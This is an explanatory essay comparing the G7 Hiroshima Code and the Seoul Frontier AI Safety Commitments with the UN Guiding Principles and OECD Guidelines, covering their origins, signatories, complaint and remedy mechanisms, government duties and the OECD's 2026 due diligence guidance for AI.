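# AI company pledges brokered by governments, compared with the UN Guiding Principles and the OECD Guidelines

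## The four documents and how they came about

Lawyers use the term "soft law" for written standards of conduct that governments endorse but that no court enforces as such. Governments have long used soft law with multinational companies, and since 2023 they have also used it with the developers of the most capable AI systems. The older standards, which apply to companies in every industry, are the OECD Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises (the OECD Guidelines), from 1976, and the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights (the Guiding Principles), from 2011. The AI pledges are the Hiroshima Code, which the G7 governments issued in 2023, and the Frontier AI Safety Commitments (the Seoul Commitments), which sixteen companies accepted at a summit in May 2024.

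None of the four documents is legally binding on companies. They differ considerably in who wrote them, how long they took to write and what governments themselves committed to do.

### The OECD Guidelines

On 21 June 1976 the members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), mostly rich market economies, adopted the *Declaration on International Investment and Multinational Enterprises* (1976). It was a bargain in which governments agreed to treat foreign-owned companies no worse than domestic ones and jointly recommended a code of good conduct to the companies. That code, an annex to the Declaration, is the OECD Guidelines. By June 2023, 51 governments had adhered to the Declaration, including thirteen from outside the OECD, such as Brazil, Egypt and Ukraine.

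Companies' observance of the OECD Guidelines is "voluntary and not legally enforceable" (OECD, 2023). However, a binding decision of the OECD's Council requires each adhering government to work towards making the Guidelines effective and to set up a National Contact Point, an office that promotes them and handles complaints.

Governments have revised the OECD Guidelines several times, and two revisions matter most for AI. The OECD traces the first to 2009, when the National Contact Points suggested a review. A consultation with business, unions and campaign groups followed that December, and ministers adopted the result on 25 May 2011. Letnar Cernic (2012), in *The 2011 Update of the OECD Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises*, counts it as the fifth update since 1976. Its main addition was a chapter on human rights, the first in the Guidelines' 35-year history. The chapter drew on the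 Guiding Principles, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *OECD Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises Revised for 2011* (2011).

The second revision dates from 8 June 2023. The adhering governments and the European Union carried it out, with two public consultations and formal roles for business, trade union and civil society bodies. They added recommendations on climate, on reprisals against critics and, most relevant to AI, on how companies should examine the harm that developing, selling, licensing and using technology may cause.

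### The Guiding Principles

The UN tried for decades to write rules for multinational companies, with little success. The law professor John Knox describes these attempts in *The Human Rights Council Endorses “Guiding Principles” for Corporations*, published by the American Society of International Law. Governments negotiated a draft code of conduct through the 1970s and 1980s, then gave up. In 2003 a UN expert body proposed the Draft Norms, which sought to place on companies, directly under international law, the same range of human rights duties that states accept by treaty. Human rights groups backed the Norms, but most companies opposed them, and the governments on the UN Commission on Human Rights declined to adopt them.

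In 2005 the Commission asked for a special representative to start again, and UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan chose John Ruggie, a Harvard professor. Ruggie rejected the premise of the Norms, holding that human rights law places no direct duties on companies, except possibly for the gravest crimes, such as genocide and slavery. He also thought that states would need many years to negotiate a text that changed this, if they ever finished. So he set out to clarify what existing law already required of states and what society already expected of companies.

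*Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (Ruggie, 2011) describes the six years of work that followed. Ruggie first gathered evidence on abuses, laws and company practice. In 2008 he recommended only that the Human Rights Council, the Commission's successor, support a framework of three pillars. The Council welcomed the framework unanimously, and he spent three more years turning it into 31 principles with commentary. By January 2011 he had held 47 international consultations and received about a hundred written submissions, and ten companies had tried out part of the draft internally.

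The three pillars give the Guiding Principles their shape:

- States have a duty to protect people against human rights abuse by third parties, companies included.
- Companies have a responsibility to respect human rights, whatever the state they operate in does or fails to do.
- Victims need access to remedy, through courts and by other routes.

Several terms common in discussions of corporate responsibility come from this text. An adverse impact, in its broad sense, is harm to people, the environment or society that a company causes, contributes to or is directly linked to through a business partner. The Guiding Principles cover only harm to human rights, while the OECD Guidelines cover the wider range. A chemical plant that poisons a river causes the harm. A clothing brand that sets its supplier impossible deadlines contributes to the forced overtime that results. If the supplier, against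 the brand's instructions, passes work to a shop that employs children, the brand is directly linked to the harm but does not cause or contribute to it. The company's responsibility decreases from one case to the next, but it has some in all three.

Due diligence is the continuing process by which a company finds such harm, prevents or reduces it, tracks whether its measures work and reports on them. Ruggie lets a company include this in its ordinary risk management, provided it looks at risks to other people as well as risks to itself. The OECD Guidelines define due diligence in nearly the same words. Remedy means making good a harm already done, for example by restitution, compensation, an apology or a guarantee against repetition.

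The UN Human Rights Council endorsed the Guiding Principles without a vote on 16 June 2011. The resolution, *Human rights and transnational corporations and other business enterprises* (2011), had 38 co-sponsors. Ruggie (2015) pointed out that neither the Council nor the old Commission had "endorsed" a normative text before. The endorsement carries political weight but no new legal force. Ruggie wrote in the Principles that they create no new obligations under international law, and that companies' responsibility to respect human rights is separate from legal liability. The duties in the first pillar do bind states, but states had already accepted them by treaty.

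The reception reversed the sides in the dispute over the Norms. Knox reports that companies welcomed the Principles more warmly than human rights groups did, and that some of those groups found the text too weak. On the day of the endorsement, Human Rights Watch (2011) objected that the Council had refused to create a mechanism to assess whether companies and governments applied the Principles, and had settled for a five-member working group to promote them. The core of the complaint was right, though it was a little harsh on the resolution, which also provided for the working group to make country visits and suggest ways to widen access to remedy. Critics of the AI pledges made much the same complaint thirteen years later.

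### The Hiroshima Code

The G7 consists of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Japan held the presidency in 2023 and hosted that year's summit in Hiroshima, which gave the Hiroshima AI Process, a set of talks on AI, its name. *Documents of Achievement*, the Japanese government's page for the process, describes the result as a policy framework with two major components. One is a set of guiding principles for everybody who builds or uses AI. The other is the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, which covers the most advanced systems.

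The Code consists of eleven recommended actions. Governments write in their own voice ("we call on organizations") and describe the Code as "voluntary guidance", which is also its legal status. It names no company. Businesses, universities, civil society groups and public bodies may all endorse it. A few passages are worded as promises, such as one in which "organizations commit" to collaborate on reducing risks, but those organisations had signed nothing when the G7 published the Code. A company adopts the Code only by choosing to endorse it or to take part in the Hiroshima reporting framework, a voluntary questionnaire that the OECD opened in February 2025.

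The G7 governments presented the Code as an interim measure. They asked organisations to follow it while governments worked out "more enduring and/or detailed" rules, and they promised to develop ways of monitoring it. In the same paragraph as the Code, they also named the Guiding Principles and the OECD Guidelines as standards that private companies should follow. The drafters of the first AI pledge therefore knew the older standards well and meant the Code to apply alongside them, which supports comparing the two pairs.

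### The Seoul Commitments

The other AI pledge, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, came out of a series of summits that the UK began at Bletchley Park in November 2023. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*, eight companies agreed there to give outsiders deeper access to their models before release. The UK and South Korea hosted the next summit on 21 and 22 May 2024, and on its first day they announced that sixteen companies had accepted the commitments.

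TechRepublic's *AI Seoul Summit* lists the sixteen by home country:

| Home country | First signatories, 21 May 2024 |
|---|---|
| United States | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI |
| South Korea | Naver, Samsung Electronics |
| United Arab Emirates | G42, Technology Innovation Institute |
| Canada | Cohere |
| France | Mistral AI |
| China | Zhipu.ai |

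Four more companies joined on 7 February 2025, days before the follow-up summit in Paris, bringing the total to twenty. MLex (2025) identified the four as the chipmaker Nvidia, the start-up Magic and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and 01.AI. The UK government's official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), showed no later additions as of June 2026.

AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a copy in an online archive of AI policy documents, preserves the text as the two governments first published it. The signatories "undertake" to follow a list of "voluntary commitments". These apply only to frontier AI, meaning general-purpose models or systems that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced existing ones, so a model that counted as frontier AI in May 2024 may fall well outside the definition two years later. Each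 company also promised to publish a safety framework by the French summit, explaining how it assesses severe risks and what it will do if they grow too large. A threshold is the point at which a developer would call a severe risk intolerable unless it took adequate measures against it.

It is hard to establish who wrote the Seoul Commitments. In its press release, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), the UK government claimed that the two governments had "secured commitment" from the companies, which suggests that the governments asked for the pledges. In the same release, South Korea's minister credited the companies with establishing the text "in collaboration with" the governments. AGORA's editors classify the text as a proposal from a private company, while the UK government files it under "Guidance", as it would its own advice. The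 governments and companies probably drafted it jointly, with no fixed author. Ruggie took six years over the UN Guiding Principles and published a full draft for comment, whereas the summit organisers had about six months after Bletchley, and the press release mentions no public consultation on the wording.

Governments made their own promises in a separate text, *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australian Government, 2024), in which the leaders of ten countries and the European Union affirmed their support for international cooperation on AI. China and the United Arab Emirates did not join the declaration, although three of the sixteen companies that made pledges at the summit are based in those countries.

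Nobody involved claimed that the pledges were legally binding. Yoshua Bengio, the AI researcher who led the scientific report for the summits, welcomed them in the press release but added that other regulatory measures would have to accompany them. Computer Weekly asked the British department in charge about mandatory commitments, and it replied that the agreements "speak for themselves" (*AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, 2024).

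### Brokered promises, and how to judge them

Governments brokered both AI pledges, and companies made the promises. In Hiroshima, officials wrote the text and left companies to come forward later. In Seoul, officials convened the meeting and provided publicity, and companies signed immediately. Under the older standards, by contrast, governments tell all companies what they expect, and no company needs to sign.

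Four questions can be put to all of these texts:

1. **Specificity.** How precisely does the text tell a company what to do, so that an outsider could say whether the company had done it?
2. **Checking.** Does anyone other than the company look at what it did?
3. **Complaints.** Can a person who has suffered harm raise it through an established channel (a grievance mechanism) and seek remedy?
4. **Follow-through.** Do companies in fact do what the text asks?

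Comparing the AI pledges with other soft law is more informative than the usual comparison with a statute, such as the European Union's AI Act. A statute comes with a regulator, courts and fines, and any voluntary text lacks these, whatever its wording. No court enforces the OECD Guidelines against companies either, so if they offer something that the Seoul Commitments lack, the reason cannot be that the Commitments have no legal force. The people who designed the pledges could have included it without passing a law that binds companies.

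This comparison sets a low bar, since a pledge might match the best soft law in the world and still be too weak for the risks at stake. That is a good argument about whether to legislate, but it doesn't help anyone decide which weaknesses of a voluntary pledge are avoidable.

The comparison has to allow for two differences. The OECD Guidelines are backed by a decision that binds governments, so part of their machinery is hard law, though none of it binds companies. The older standards have also had far more time. By late 2026 the OECD Guidelines are fifty years old and the Guiding Principles fifteen, while the Hiroshima Code is three and the Seoul Commitments a little over two. The newness of the AI pledges is a fair excuse for a thin record of follow-through, but a weaker one for leaving out a complaints channel, because the drafters had working models to copy by 2023.

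## Three views of what the AI pledges lack

People disagree about whether the missing complaints channel is a defect. Most people who work on business and human rights think it is, and they want AI standards rebuilt on the model of the UN Guiding Principles and the OECD Guidelines. Developers and the governments that brokered the pledges think the pledges suit the risks they cover. Others see both the pledges and the older voluntary standards as a stopgap until binding law arrives.

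Most people with these views commented on one text at a time and did not compare the two pairs, so several only partly fit the view they are grouped under.

### Rebuild the pledges on the older standards

OECD Watch is a network of civil society groups that follows how governments and companies apply the OECD Guidelines. It lobbied for two years for strong wording in the OECD's guidance on due diligence for AI, and was disappointed by the version published in 2026. One of its complaints was that the OECD only hinted at the gaps in other AI standards and laws, "particularly on stakeholder engagement and remedy". It wanted the OECD to press for those standards to be recentred on the OECD's own six-step due diligence process.

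The OECD's guidance lists provisions of the Hiroshima Code alongside its own due diligence steps, as it does with EU laws and technical standards. This suggests that the OECD sees the Code as compatible with due diligence.

Lucy Purdon, a consultant on technology and human rights, explained why remedy matters in *Regulating AI is messy* (2024), a guest commentary for the Institute for Human Rights and Business (IHRB). She wrote twelve days before the Seoul summit that the proposals then in circulation did not make clear how people harmed by AI could seek redress. Victims of pornographic deepfakes need a way to identify the perpetrator and remove the images. People who lose a job or a welfare payment because of an algorithm need to know it played a part before they can contest the outcome. She added that remedy is also practical, because finding and repairing a wrong stops the same mistake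 from recurring.

Her examples mostly concern employers, officials and abusers who use AI, rather than the severe risks that the Seoul Commitments address. Defenders of the pledges could fairly reply that she was describing a different problem.

That reply works less well against Allison-Hope, Kelley and colleagues (2025), in *Ten Insights From Other Domains That Inform Responsible AI Frameworks*, because they include the Hiroshima Code among the frameworks they want to improve. They are not outsiders to the industry either. Dunstan Allison-Hope is a consultant, and his four co-authors work or have worked at Google, which signed the Seoul Commitments. They make three main arguments for building on the Guiding Principles and the OECD Guidelines:

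- Companies would face fewer sets of requirements that differ only slightly from one another.
- Developers would share a vocabulary with the hospitals, shops and banks that use their systems, since those businesses generally know the older standards better than they know specialist AI ones.
- Everyone could rank harms by the same three criteria from the Guiding Principles, which are how many people a harm affects, how grave it is and whether anyone can put it right.

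They also value complaints because complaints show a company how risks are changing after its formal assessment.

However, Allison-Hope and colleagues would adapt the older methods for AI. They think the risks of AI in use shift too quickly for annual reviews, so they would borrow from cybersecurity, where teams watch for threats continuously. They also want the risk process to allow for "getting to no", meaning that a company may abandon a product altogether. The Seoul Commitments already provide for this, since signatories promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds.

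Critics in this camp also want governments to take on duties. The UN human rights office runs the B-Tech project, which applies the Guiding Principles to digital technology. In *B-Tech publishes foundational papers on generative AI* (2023), which appeared weeks after the Hiroshima Code, the project called on states to use a "smart-mix" of regulation, guidance, incentives and transparency requirements. It also argued that due diligence by the developers of foundation models would give everyone further along the chain a basis for managing risk. Chatham House, the British think tank, recommended that the UN publish a "sister document" to the Guiding Principles for AI, covering the duties of states, the responsibilities of companies and remedy. Neither body criticized the AI pledges by name, but of the three subjects Chatham House listed, the pledges cover only the responsibilities of companies,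 and only in part.

Another complaint is that human rights enter AI governance too late. According to Research ICT Africa's *Human Rights at the drawing board* (2026), this usually happens only after a company has deployed a system, the harm has surfaced and the courts have become involved. B-Tech has responded with a toolkit that covers the whole life of an AI system. The Seoul Commitments ask each company to explain "how, if at all" it involves civil society and the public in assessing risk, so a company can comply by saying that it consults nobody.

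*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) is the most direct attack on the Seoul Commitments in this vein. It examines them together with the promises companies made to the White House in 2023 and three companies' own safety frameworks. Its central finding is that self-reporting, with no outside verification, is the only accountability mechanism, and that people affected by these companies have no practical way to contest their decisions. The paper cites OpenAI's decision in 2024 to dissolve its superalignment team, which worked on controlling future systems more capable than people. Senior safety researchers left, and no accountability mechanism came into play. The voluntary commitments fail four of the paper's six dimensions of good governance and show strain on the other two.

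One objection concerns the Hiroshima Code, whose preamble refers to the older standards. A commentary on the International Bar Association's *G7 Hiroshima Process international guiding principles for developing advanced AI systems* page concludes that companies are therefore expected to carry out human rights due diligence and set up effective grievance mechanisms. If that is right, the Code includes the missing parts by reference, and the criticism applies mainly to the Seoul commitments, which contain no such passage. But a reference in a preamble is a weak basis for expecting companies to set up grievance mechanisms.

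### Keep the pledges as they are

The UK government's press release on the first day of the Seoul summit contains most of the case for the pledges. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, said that the commitments would ensure that leading companies provide "transparency and accountability on their plans to develop safe AI". Others quoted in the release gave more specific reasons. Anna Makanju of OpenAI welcomed the emphasis on "refining approaches alongside the science". Gillian Hadfield, a scholar at the University of Toronto, praised the flexibility to change "as the landscape evolves", and pointed out that governments and the public could not see enough to assess the risks for themselves. Ben Garfinkel, director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, expected the commitments to help the public judge whether individual companies were doing enough.

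A government collected these endorsements for a launch, so they are unlikely to contain much discussion of weaknesses. Still, they include a serious argument based on three features of the Seoul Commitments: the thresholds, the freedom to revise and the speed of agreement.

The thresholds matter most. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading developers, describes safety frameworks as a response to a new kind of problem, in which capabilities change quickly and "may eventually exceed human understanding in key domains". The Forum's main concerns are advanced cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Under these frameworks, a developer identifies in advance the point at which a model would pose a significant new risk, tests whether its models are approaching that point, and prepares proportionate safeguards. Beth Barnes of METR, a non-profit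 that evaluates AI models, made a similar point in the UK government's release when she called for international agreement on "red lines".

The Forum's argument implies, though the Forum does not say so, that when AI could cause harm on the scale of a pandemic, almost everything depends on what a company does beforehand. A complaint to a National Contact Point comes after somebody has suffered harm, and compensation or an apology is of little use to people who have died in a pandemic that someone engineered with a model's help.

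This is a good argument for thresholds but a weaker one for leaving out remedy. A company can set thresholds and also provide remedy, and a frontier model can injure people in ordinary ways long before it reaches any threshold. The older standards also call for preventive due diligence, and the Guiding Principles' criteria rank irreparable harm among the most severe. But they don't require companies to fix a stopping point in advance.

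The freedom to revise is more contentious. Under the Seoul Commitments, a company may change its approach as the science evolves, as long as it publishes the change and its reasons. This is valuable in a field where a test can become obsolete within months, but the company itself makes the revisions. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* notes that Anthropic revised its safety framework without consulting affected people, safety researchers or governments, and that outside observers called the result a significant weakening. The governments behind the OECD Guidelines also revise them, but they consult outsiders first.

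As for speed, no binding agreement could plausibly have matched the six months or so that the organisers at Seoul needed.

It is harder to find anyone who holds the rest of this view, that the older standards are too slow and weak for AI. Nobody in the UK government's release mentions the Guiding Principles or the OECD Guidelines. The best support for the claim that these standards are too slow comes from people who want to keep them. Allison-Hope and colleagues concede that formal risk assessments take a long time and "do not coexist well" with the way companies develop AI, and suggest a running register of risks with regular reviews instead. Support for the claim that the standards are too weak comes mainly from campaigners who want binding law.

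Business groups defend voluntary standards in general, but their case only partly applies to the AI pledges. In its position paper *Ten Lessons Learned from 50 Years of Responsible Business Conduct* (2026), Business at OECD, which represents employers' organisations at the OECD, credits the voluntary status of the OECD Guidelines for their wide adoption. It also defends due diligence as a standard of effort, since a company often has poor information about its more distant suppliers and cannot promise that no harm will occur. It argues that rigid rules encourage companies to treat compliance as a box-ticking exercise.

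Its main example is a 2012 US rule meant to cut off money to armed groups by requiring companies to disclose whether certain minerals in their products came from the Democratic Republic of Congo or its neighbours. In 2024 the US Government Accountability Office found no evidence that the rule had reduced violence there. The rule had even contributed to the spread of violence around small gold mines, because gold is easier to carry and harder to trace than the other minerals.

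The example shows that a narrow mandatory rule can go wrong, but not that a voluntary one would have worked better. The paper's other evidence is a survey of 47 companies, 80% of which said that the OECD's Guidelines or due diligence guidance had influenced their approach. The sample is small, and "influenced" can mean very little. More importantly, the standard that Business at OECD defends comes with a complaints office in every adhering country. The paper also says that governments remain primarily responsible for enforcing the law and providing access to remedy. So it supports keeping the AI pledges voluntary, but gives no reason to leave out a complaints channel.

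The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the latest edition of the scientific review that grew out of the summits, is a more neutral source. It describes safety frameworks as the most detailed form of voluntary risk management that organisations currently use, which strongly supports those who defend the pledges on grounds of fit. But it also describes the frameworks' effectiveness as uncertain, partly because no standardised external audits exist, and warns that the frameworks may not ensure effective risk management on their own.

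### Replace or back both with law

Several of those who welcomed the Seoul Commitments expected legislation to follow. Dan Hendrycks, then safety adviser to xAI, said in the UK government's release that they helped "lay the foundation for concrete domestic regulation". Yoshua Bengio was firmer and thought it obvious that other regulatory measures would have to accompany the pledge. He wanted these measures to supplement the pledge, not replace it, because he especially welcomed the companies' promise to halt models that present extreme risks. He did not comment on the older standards, and therefore shares only part of the view that both the AI pledges and the older standards are stopgaps.

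The other half has a longer history. Ruggie published a draft of the Guiding Principles in November 2010. In January 2011, human rights organisations including Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and the International Commission of Jurists replied with the *Joint Civil Society Statement on the draft Guiding Principles* (2011). They objected first to the wording. Eleven of the draft principles told states to take "appropriate" steps or actions, with little indication of what would be appropriate. Another said that states should "encourage" companies to respect human rights abroad, although Ruggie had written in 2008 of growing recognition that states should take regulatory action.

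The groups wanted the text to call on states to make due diligence mandatory for both private and state-owned companies, and to have independent monitors check it. They also thought the draft neglected the right to a remedy, because it covered grievance mechanisms at length but devoted a single principle to courts. They did not consider voluntary complaint schemes, including those that companies run themselves, an adequate safeguard against abuse.

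Critics now make many similar complaints about the AI pledges, but the 2011 complaints were about the text that those critics now treat as the model.

The dispute reached the *Financial Times* on 17 January. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, an online archive, lists the exchanges that followed in *Critiques of Guiding Principles by Amnesty Intl., Human Rights Watch, FIDH, others*. Ruggie replied the same day in a *Letter to the Editor, Financial Times*. He wrote that the groups kept telling the world that no global standards existed, that they used his framework constantly, and that they "would have a lot to answer for" if they opposed the endorsement. Stéphane Brabant, a lawyer, wrote in a *Commentary regarding joint civil society statement on draft Guiding Principles* that rejecting the text might leave nothing equivalent for some time, just when companies were willing to accept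 soft law. Amnesty International and FIDH, a federation of human rights groups, published rejoinders within days.

Brabant argues that a text companies will accept now is better than a stronger one that may never come. This is also the best argument for the speed of the Seoul Commitments. Its weakness in both cases is that governments may stop once they have the weaker text.

Human Rights Watch thought this had happened when the Human Rights Council endorsed the final version that June. Its business director, Arvind Ganesan, said the Council had endorsed a world where companies are "encouraged, but not obliged, to respect human rights". The organisation contrasted the vote with one on the same day at the International Labour Organization (ILO), whose members adopted a treaty on domestic workers that requires governments to regulate private employment agencies and investigate complaints. The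 contrast is useful but not quite fair, because the ILO exists largely to write labour treaties, while the Council had inherited the dispute over the Draft Norms.

Human Rights Watch called the Guiding Principles a partial answer and said they "were never intended to stand on their own". A year earlier, Human Rights Watch (2010) had reminded the Council that its 2008 resolution left room for later initiatives, such as "a relevant, comprehensive international framework". In June 2014, after a proposal from Ecuador and South Africa, the Council voted to open negotiations on a binding treaty.

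Some people now make the same demand for AI. Rutgers AI Ethics Lab's *Promoting and Advancing Human Rights in Global AI Ecosystems* (2025) calls on the Council to begin discussions on a binding convention, with rights to opt out, obtain explanations and seek remedy. It cites the endorsement of the Guiding Principles as a sign of what the Council can do, while Human Rights Watch drew roughly the opposite lesson.

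In *Artificial intelligence procurement and deployment* (2025), the UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights, which the Council set up in 2011, observed a shift from voluntary guidelines to binding rules. It noted calls for a multilateral treaty but did not clearly endorse them. It was writing about organisations that buy and use AI, mostly for narrow tasks, not about developers. Its account also suggests that laws can have gaps as large as those in a pledge. The EU's AI Act lets companies export systems that it bans within the EU. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, the first binding treaty in the field, lets each signatory decide how far, if at all, to apply its measures to private companies that are not acting for public authorities.

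The IHRB combines this view with the demand for remedy. Its *Submission to the United Nations Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) proposes risk disclosure before deployment, independent audits and structured attempts to make systems fail, all "binding on companies, not merely encouraged". The institute also regards access to remedy as underdeveloped and asks what leverage governments would have over a major developer that declined to take part. A voluntary pledge gives them none, and a treaty gives them some only if the developer's home state ratifies it.

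### The questions of fact

Part of this disagreement is about priorities, and no evidence will settle how much weight a rare catastrophe deserves against frequent smaller injuries. Much of the rest turns on six questions of fact:

1. Whom does each document address, and do the older standards already cover AI developers? If they do, the critics are asking for less than it seems, because governments already expect these companies to provide remedy.
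2. How precisely does each text tell a company what to do? Defenders of the pledges rely on thresholds being definite, while the groups that opposed Ruggie's draft found it vague.
3. Who checks what companies do, and what do they check? Garfinkel expected the public to be able to judge companies from what they publish.
4. Where can an affected person complain, and how often does a complaint lead to remedy? The case for copying the older standards is weaker if their complaints offices rarely deliver.
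5. Have companies kept the AI pledges, and is their record under the older standards any better?
6. Do voluntary standards turn into law, as Hendrycks hoped, or do governments settle for them, as Human Rights Watch feared?

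## Whom the documents address, and whether the older ones already cover AI developers

Whether the older standards already cover AI developers depends on whom governments wrote each document for.

| Document | Who should follow it | Must a company agree first? | What governments took on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guiding Principles | Every business | No | A duty to protect people against abuse by companies |
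| OECD Guidelines | Multinationals operating in or from adhering countries | No | A binding obligation to run a National Contact Point |
| Hiroshima Code | Organisations developing the most advanced AI | No, though they may endorse it | A promise to propose monitoring tools |
| Seoul Commitments | Twenty companies | Yes | Nothing |

### Companies that signed and companies that did not

The Guiding Principles apply to all states and all businesses, whatever their size, sector, location, ownership or structure. A small company may need simpler procedures than a large one, but it has the same responsibility. The Guiding Principles therefore apply to an AI developer from its founding, whether or not it endorses them.

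The OECD Guidelines have a slightly narrower reach. Adhering governments recommend them to multinational companies that operate in or from their territory, and expect those companies to observe them wherever they do business. The governments chose not to define "multinational" precisely. According to the OECD, the main factors are whether a company's structure or activities are international and its commercial form and purpose. A start-up with one office that sells access to its model worldwide would probably qualify. The Guidelines also cover small companies, although the OECD expects less elaborate due diligence from them.

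The G7 governments addressed the Hiroshima Code to organisations in general, much as governments do in the OECD Guidelines. A few passages are worded as promises, probably because some of the Code's wording closely follows the promises that American companies made to the White House in July 2023. In form, the Code is still much closer to the OECD Guidelines than to the Seoul Commitments, because it addresses developers without their having to do anything.

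The Seoul Commitments apply only to the twenty companies that signed them. The Chinese developer DeepSeek, for example, did not sign, so they do not cover it, however capable its models are. A new developer would be covered only if it signed.

Signed pledges have the advantage that a company can't later say it never agreed to them. A company accused of ignoring the OECD Guidelines can truthfully say this, although governments never asked for its agreement.

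The Seoul list also includes companies that the OECD Guidelines cover poorly. Fifteen of the twenty are based in the United States, South Korea, Canada or France, all of which adhere to the OECD Guidelines. The other five are based in China and the United Arab Emirates, which had not adhered by 2023, so the OECD Guidelines cover them only if they operate in a country that has. The Guiding Principles cover all five, but China and the UAE have no National Contact Point that could hear a complaint about these companies.

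A short list of companies may also be enough for the most dangerous systems, because few can build them. The OECD similarly calls some large companies in supply chains, including the makers of foundation models, "control points", meaning that a small number of them deal with a great many others. It suggests that companies concentrate their checks on these control points. But plenty of harm from AI happens at companies that no list of frontier developers will include, such as a firm that labels training data or an employer that monitors its staff.

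### What governments took on themselves

The first ten of the 31 Guiding Principles cover the duties of states. Under these principles, each state should enforce laws that require companies to respect human rights, check periodically whether those laws are adequate, and fill any gaps. They also call for a state to do more when it owns a company or buys from one, which is relevant to AI because governments buy a lot of it and some own developers.

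The OECD Guidelines require adhering governments to run a National Contact Point. This duty is narrower than the one the Guiding Principles place on governments, but it is easier to verify because the test is whether a government has a functioning office.

In the Hiroshima Code, the G7 governments committed only "to develop proposals" for monitoring tools, and in the next sentence they wrote that they "may explore" developing monitoring mechanisms. They have since gone further by asking the OECD to find ways of monitoring how organisations apply the Code, according to the G7's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024). The result was the Hiroshima reporting framework, whose first round produced 25 reports, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*.

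The Seoul Commitments contain no comparable promise. Governments appear in them mainly as "home governments", which means the government of the country where a company has its headquarters. The text that AGORA preserves gives home governments four roles:

- A company should consider the results of any tests they carry out on its models.
- It should seek their input when it sets its thresholds.
- Its thresholds should align with relevant international agreements that they have joined.
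- It should share with them the details that it can't publish.

The words "as appropriate" qualify all of these except the third. All four are things the company does. The government doesn't have to test a model, respond when a company asks for input, or read what a company sends.

The headquarters rule also means that if an American company's model harms somebody in Brazil, the American government is the only one with a defined role under the Seoul Commitments. Under the OECD Guidelines, the person could complain to the National Contact Point in the United States, or to Brazil's if the company operates there. The headquarters rule also works oddly for the Technology Innovation Institute, which belongs to the government of Abu Dhabi. The home government it consults about thresholds is closely tied to its owner.

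The summit organisers had a reasonable excuse for some of this, because companies can't make promises on behalf of governments, and China did not even join the governments' own declaration at Seoul. But the UK and South Korea could have made promises for themselves in the same document. The UK had set up an institute to test AI models six months earlier, and could at least have promised to review the frameworks of companies based in the UK.

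### The older standards in the Hiroshima preamble

The G7 governments assumed that the older standards cover AI developers, since the preamble to the Hiroshima Code names both the UN Guiding Principles and the OECD Guidelines. It says private sector activities "should be in line with" such standards, while states "must abide by" their human rights obligations. The difference between "should" and "must" reflects the law, since treaties bind states while companies are only expected to follow the standards.

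The reference confirms that the older standards apply but does little to extend them. All seven G7 governments already adhered to the OECD Guidelines, so developers based in those countries would have been covered anyway.

It also has little practical effect, because it is outside the eleven recommended actions, none of which mentions human rights due diligence, grievance mechanisms or remedy. The OECD built its questionnaire around those actions, so companies reporting on the Code report mainly on them.

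The Seoul Commitments share most of the Hiroshima Code's substance but leave out its reference to the older standards. Signatories affirmed eight "current best practices", including testing models for severe threats, guarding against theft by insiders and publishing what models can and can't do. These match eight of the Code's eleven actions. The other three concern risk management policies, technical standards and data, and the main Seoul text deals with the first two in its own way. The same eight practices appear in the 2023 White House promises, so the drafters may have copied them from there without considering a reference to the older standards.

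An American company that signed the Seoul Commitments is still subject to the Guiding Principles and the OECD Guidelines, even though the Commitments don't refer to them. Defenders of the pledges can therefore reasonably argue that the Seoul organisers were free to concentrate on severe risks because the older standards already call for remedy. They are right about coverage, but someone reading the Seoul Commitments would not learn that the older standards also apply. The organisers could have fixed that with one sentence like the one in the Hiroshima preamble.

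### The OECD's guidance for AI

The *OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (OECD, 2026), published on 19 February 2026, explains how the OECD Guidelines apply to AI. An expert group of more than 100 people from governments, companies, trade unions and civil society did the preparatory work, and two OECD committees approved the text in January 2026. All the OECD's member countries, 17 partner governments and the EU back it, according to an OECD blog post. Only 13 governments from outside the OECD had adhered to the Guidelines by 2023. The guidance probably has more backers outside the OECD because it also implements the OECD's AI Principles, a separate recommendation to governments and AI developers with its own list of adherents.

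The guidance is voluntary and explains existing expectations without creating new legal obligations. The OECD also warns companies not to rely on it as a blueprint for complying with laws that draw on the Guidelines.

It divides companies into three groups:

- Suppliers of inputs, such as data, computing power, chips and money. Investors are in this group.
- Companies that design, build, test, deploy or operate AI systems.
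- Companies in any industry that use AI in their operations, products or services.

A company can belong to more than one group. Microsoft, for instance, sells computing power, builds AI systems and uses them. The OECD expects due diligence from all three groups, though most of the practical examples are for the second. The Seoul Commitments and most of the Hiroshima Code cover only part of the second group.

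Every company then follows the same six steps, which the OECD first set out for companies in general:

1. Build responsible conduct into its policies and management, for example by making the board responsible for AI.
2. Identify and assess harm, beginning where it is likely to be most serious.
3. Stop, prevent or reduce the harm.
4. Track whether these measures work.
5. Communicate what it has found and done.
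6. Provide remedy, or cooperate in providing it, when the company has caused or contributed to harm.

The OECD uses invented companies to show what a developer is responsible for. One developer trains a model on its users' private data without properly informing them, and causes harm when the model leaks the data. Another designs a system for monitoring workers and sells it to a company with a record of illegal union-busting, which uses it to decide whom to dismiss. That developer contributes to the harm because it built in too few safeguards and the customer's record made abuse more likely. If a university buys the same system for a study and then secretly monitors its own staff, the developer has not contributed, since it had little reason to expect this.

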